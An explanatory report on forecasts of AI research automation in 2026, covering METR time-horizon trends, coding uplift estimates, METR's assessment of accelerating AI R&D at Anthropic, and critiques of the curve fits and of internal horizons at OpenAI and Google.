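In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. By August, they preferred another method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the growth should be.

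Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. If it doubles every D months, the wait is:

months = D · log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

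Uplift has an advantage here because the forecast is not very sensitive to its final value. Raising that value from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds only three and a half months, whereas plausible values for the required horizon range from a month to many years. The present uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey that April, Anthropic staff reported an average of 4. The same formula gives May 2029 with a present uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4.

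Taken literally, the survey figure means that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that "very unlikely". Lifland and colleagues also expected employees to overestimate the uplift, but argued that a steady bias would have little effect on the estimated growth rate. The reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo's figure of five months was a compromise with colleagues who thought growth was slower.

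The model's three anchors (horizons, uplift and company revenue) gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging but remained very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision came in November, and it came from a METR study of Anthropic rather than from the horizon graph. METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

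The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

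Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing parts include the reasons for the 80% figure. The public measurements also come from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is unsure how far they apply to more complex work. The evidence that benchmark progress has accelerated also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after.

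Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company said in a securities filing that it might reach this threshold imminently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's related early warning threshold.

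Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast in which all of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Even the most aggressive August version of their model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance by November.

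| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 | February 2027 |

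None of the first four methods extrapolates time horizons. The last still depends on them slightly, because horizons were one of the model's three anchors in August. The similar dates are weaker support than they appear, because several of the methods draw on the same company's benchmarks and staff reports. The February 2027 result is also weak because it comes from the few runs that happened to match the new evidence, to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, there is little reason to trust what those few runs predict.

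### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the speed of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers, and Cotra (2026) worked out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

As in AI 2027's model, AI speeds up only the algorithmic share of progress. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast if that share is half, or 2.5 times as fast if it is two thirds. Cotra allows for uncertainty in METR's estimates and uses a range of two to three.

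Research takes compute for experiments as well as labour, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. In the simplest model of this kind, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute grows as before, a two- to threefold gain in output therefore requires labour to speed up four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is a tenfold uplift, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

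The agreement is striking, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included every developer, and AI caused 80% of the increase, Cotra's first two steps give a labour uplift of about 2.7. Squaring is also a choice. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which labour accounts for about two thirds of research input. With that weight, researchers would need to work only about three to five times as fast to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. Even these lower figures are well above the twofold coding uplift that Kokotajlo assumed in August.

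### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

A high uplift today brings full automation of AI research closer, but it does not show whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Forethought researcher Davidson (2026) took METR's assessment as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. An explosion, in Davidson's sense, requires AI's improvement of itself to speed up over time even if compute stays fixed.

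Davidson describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The first link now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because about two years' worth of normal progress on the index apparently produced a great deal of extra labour. The last link looks a little stronger, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably came from progress being easier to make. It would look stronger still if AI did not cause the acceleration, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster.

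Compute could still limit progress at the middle link. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the view that extra labour barely helps on its own. This is also evidence against the strict proportionality in Whitfill and colleagues' model, although their model also counts experiment compute. Davidson first wrote that the finding "rules out" strong bottleneck views, but six days later softened this to say it counts against the most extreme ones. The finding does not test the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers could not discover them without more training compute.

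The AI Futures Model's results from December 2025 had not settled the same question. In its median run, with only research taste improving after full automation, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the last, so taste alone did not produce an explosion. In 38% of runs, the doublings got shorter. Davidson thinks METR's assessment makes accelerating progress more likely, but is less confident than the AI Futures team that progress will accelerate, and thinks it "could still go either way".

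## How far the trend can be trusted as a predictor

Some forecasters don't model AI research. They take METR's latest time horizon, choose a doubling time and extend the trend. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check, and most of those predicted slower growth than occurred.

### The record so far

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a forecast from the trend in August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out. Greenblatt had earlier thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, but a single jump with o3 could account for the difference. Greenblatt therefore expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which gives a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. Greenblatt also lowered the probability of fully automated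 AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

Others also found GPT-5 disappointing. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on LessWrong, gave its 80% time horizon as 25 minutes, compared with 20 for the best earlier models. One commenter called this strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025 on the graph the commenter used. The AI Futures Project had probably drawn that graph too steeply. If so, GPT-5's result was stronger evidence against the graph than against AI 2027's forecasting model.

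In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, and went higher because recent growth looked faster. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, but the uncertainty interval was so wide that Cotra relied more on a count of how many long tasks it could solve. The suite had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra raised the end-of-year guess to over 100 hours.

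*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as the boost from reinforcement learning faded. The newsletter Understanding AI doubted that anyone could yet tell whether the latest acceleration was real, because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test new models.

| Forecast | Best 50% horizon | Date |
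|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | about 16 hours (24 from GPT-5's revised horizon) | November 2026 |
| Long-run trend, as of January 2026 | a little under 20 hours | end of 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | end of 2026 |
| Tenfold growth in a year from Claude Opus 4.5 | about 50 hours | November 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours | end of 2026 |
| Measured on METR's harder tasks | about 40 hours | November 2026 |

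Faisal reports 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and far below the March guess. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months. The crudest method, which assumed that the fast recent growth would last another year, came closest, and the slowdown had not begun by November.

This success is smaller than it looks because the forecasts all cover much the same period, so one fact, that the fast trend lasted, explains nearly all of their errors. METR also changed its tasks during that period. The same caution about acceleration made another of Greenblatt's forecasts too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic is about two.

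OpenAI has assessed one of its own forecasts. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so the goal is much easier to meet than a time horizon of a few days at 50% success, let alone 80%. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

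### A curve that levels off

An exponential curve can have a good record for years and still be the wrong curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a different one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates, and γ is a ceiling that the horizon approaches. Growth is almost exponential at first, is fastest at the inflection point and then levels off. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

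That implies a ceiling of three to four hours, because an S-curve of this kind is at exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the lower end of its interval is above the predicted ceiling. The November figure is at least ten times that ceiling.

The fitting method explains much of the miss. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fits the horizon's logarithm. When error is measured in minutes, a 20-minute error on GPT-5 far outweighs a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon, so the last few models determine almost the whole curve. By this measure the S-curve had an error of 27 and METR's exponential had 340, but METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error, and Ge and colleagues accept that the two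 figures are not directly comparable.

Their second model is more interesting. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training that companies added from late 2024:

h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Both b and r are S-curves. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, staggered in time, grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, and then flattens. On this view, METR's exponential trend comes from separate breakthroughs, each arriving as the previous one fades, and will end when new breakthroughs stop arriving.

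The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This version has not clearly failed. After its inflection point r can at most double, but METR's old suite could not measure the best models of spring 2026 precisely, so a modest slowdown since June would be hard to see. The latest doubling time shows no sign of one. Ge and colleagues say they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, supports their general point. The measurements rule out a three-hour ceiling, but they do not show which of the remaining curves forecasters should extend.

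### Minutes and difficulty

METR's method also assumes that a task gets harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · θ

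α is the AI's ability and θ the difficulty of the task. In METR's version θ is simply the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let θ follow a flexible curve, called a spline, that can only rise with human time, and then let each task and each family of similar tasks be harder or easier than the curve predicts. They also allowed for repeated attempts having similar results. If attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, and the real figure is 83%. Eight runs of one AI on one task therefore provide much less information than eight separate tests.

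The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, whatever their length, and this makes the scale uneven. To check that they were not fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their models beat a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because they made better predictions for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of those AIs, the new horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. METR (2026) had called this relatively unlikely in a March note on its modelling choices.

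For forecasters, the distortion mostly affects earlier data. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and the start of 2025, the leading models crossed the flat stretch of the curve, where a small gain in ability produced a large gain in horizon. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from this. Growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon, has been on the straighter part of the curve, so the flat stretch does not explain the growth in 2025 and 2026. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that their ability estimates, once rescaled, are very close to METR's published horizons, closer than their own horizon estimates are. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of software ability in slightly wrong units.

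The times humans take to complete the tasks are another source of error. METR treats them as exact, although many rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. In November ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the calculation, and the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time barely changed. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would shift a forecast by a little over four months, which is a tolerable error.

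METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. The true horizons of recent models would then be longer than METR reports, and the doubling time would be shorter.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained leading models' time horizons in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could train on similar problems and raise its models' horizons, possibly without intending to.

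Nguyen and Fithian worry more about the next stretch of the curve, because tasks longer than about 30 hours may not fall on the same line as shorter ones. Cotra has a reason to expect that they won't. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project splits fairly well and a project of several person-years almost always has to be split. Many long projects may be bundles of tasks that each last a few weeks. If so, AIs that can reliably do 80 hours of work could manage one another and keep going on projects of any size, and the measured horizon would rise sharply.

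Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into shorter tasks will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On that scale, a year of one person's work might count as only a few weeks, and today's forecasts of one-year and three-year horizons would need new targets.

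### Work that no program can mark

METR's long tasks still have answers that a program can check. AI companies train on such problems because reinforcement learning needs a quick and dependable reward. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are harder to check. METR (2026) reported a similar split inside AI companies in June. Agents were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting existing programs or finding security holes, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgment.

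In November METR tested judgment directly. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised by the results, and said much more work was needed.

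Designing an evaluation is AI research, and close to what the AI Futures Project means by research taste. The failure is therefore good evidence that a 40-hour horizon on checkable tasks does not carry over to all the work a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do. But a score of zero shows no rate of improvement, so forecasters cannot tell from it whether useful designs are six months or six years away.

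### Inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct test of the trend is how agents perform in real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. OpenAI's data came from a second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, dated 18 November, and Google's from the documentation of a Gemini 4 model. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons and compared them with the horizons on the companies' internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

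Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by the 33-fold ratio gives a benchmark horizon of about six and a half hours for its model.

OpenAI's agents seem to fall less far short of the benchmark at a 50% success rate than at 80%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they succeed on 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. If those tasks average three hours and METR's success formula applies, success rates of 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours imply a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. That is almost exactly the horizon METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. A benchmark horizon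 of six and a half hours at 80% corresponds to at least 26 hours at 50%, so the gap is about 12-fold at 50%, compared with 33-fold at 80%.

A 12-fold gap is unsurprising. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so the difference in people could explain the whole gap at 50% if OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know their own systems. Lifland had allowed for a similar gap in AI 2027's timelines forecast, where the required horizon was 20 times as long on METR's tasks as on real company work.

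The larger gap at 80% needs a further explanation, and Naam's critics suggested that some of the delegated tasks are impossible. If nobody could complete a share u of the tasks, the measured success rate would be (1 − u) times the success rate on the rest. With u at 10%, an agent needs 89% on the possible tasks to score 80% overall, and with β = 1 its 80% horizon halves. With u just over 19%, the horizon shrinks 33-fold. With u at 20%, even a very good agent has no 80% horizon.

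So a fairly ordinary share of impossible requests could produce Naam's headline ratio, but not the 46% success rate. An agent with a 26-hour horizon should succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks. If a fifth of those tasks were impossible, it would still succeed on 72%, and about half would have to be impossible for the rate to fall to 46%. The benchmark figure may also be too high. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. By that analysis, the correction moves forecasts by no more than about a year.

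Another objection is that the Epoch index was not designed to yield task lengths. This matters most for the 133-fold ratio, which relies on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. An 80% horizon that long would normally go with a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but METR's harder tasks gave about 40 hours in November. The conversion for OpenAI's own model agrees much better with METR's results, so the 33-fold ratio is more reliable.

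Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead. That would not affect a comparison between OpenAI's model and OpenAI's work, but it could mean that agents elsewhere do much better. Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months to make up a factor of 33 at the current doubling time. Naam cannot check whether it has one, because Anthropic has not published comparable data and has redacted much of METR's evidence. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress.

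In the most serious part of his case, Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. Forecasters can correct for a constant 33-fold gap, which delays a forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But if the slower growth continues, the gap will widen, so no fixed correction will work, and Lifland's factor of 20 will be too small within a few years.

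METR's trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling in four months. OpenAI also said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, and harder tasks hold down the measured success rate even as agents improve. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. To tell whether its agents are improving slowly or the requests are getting harder, OpenAI would have to run its older agents on its researchers' current requests.
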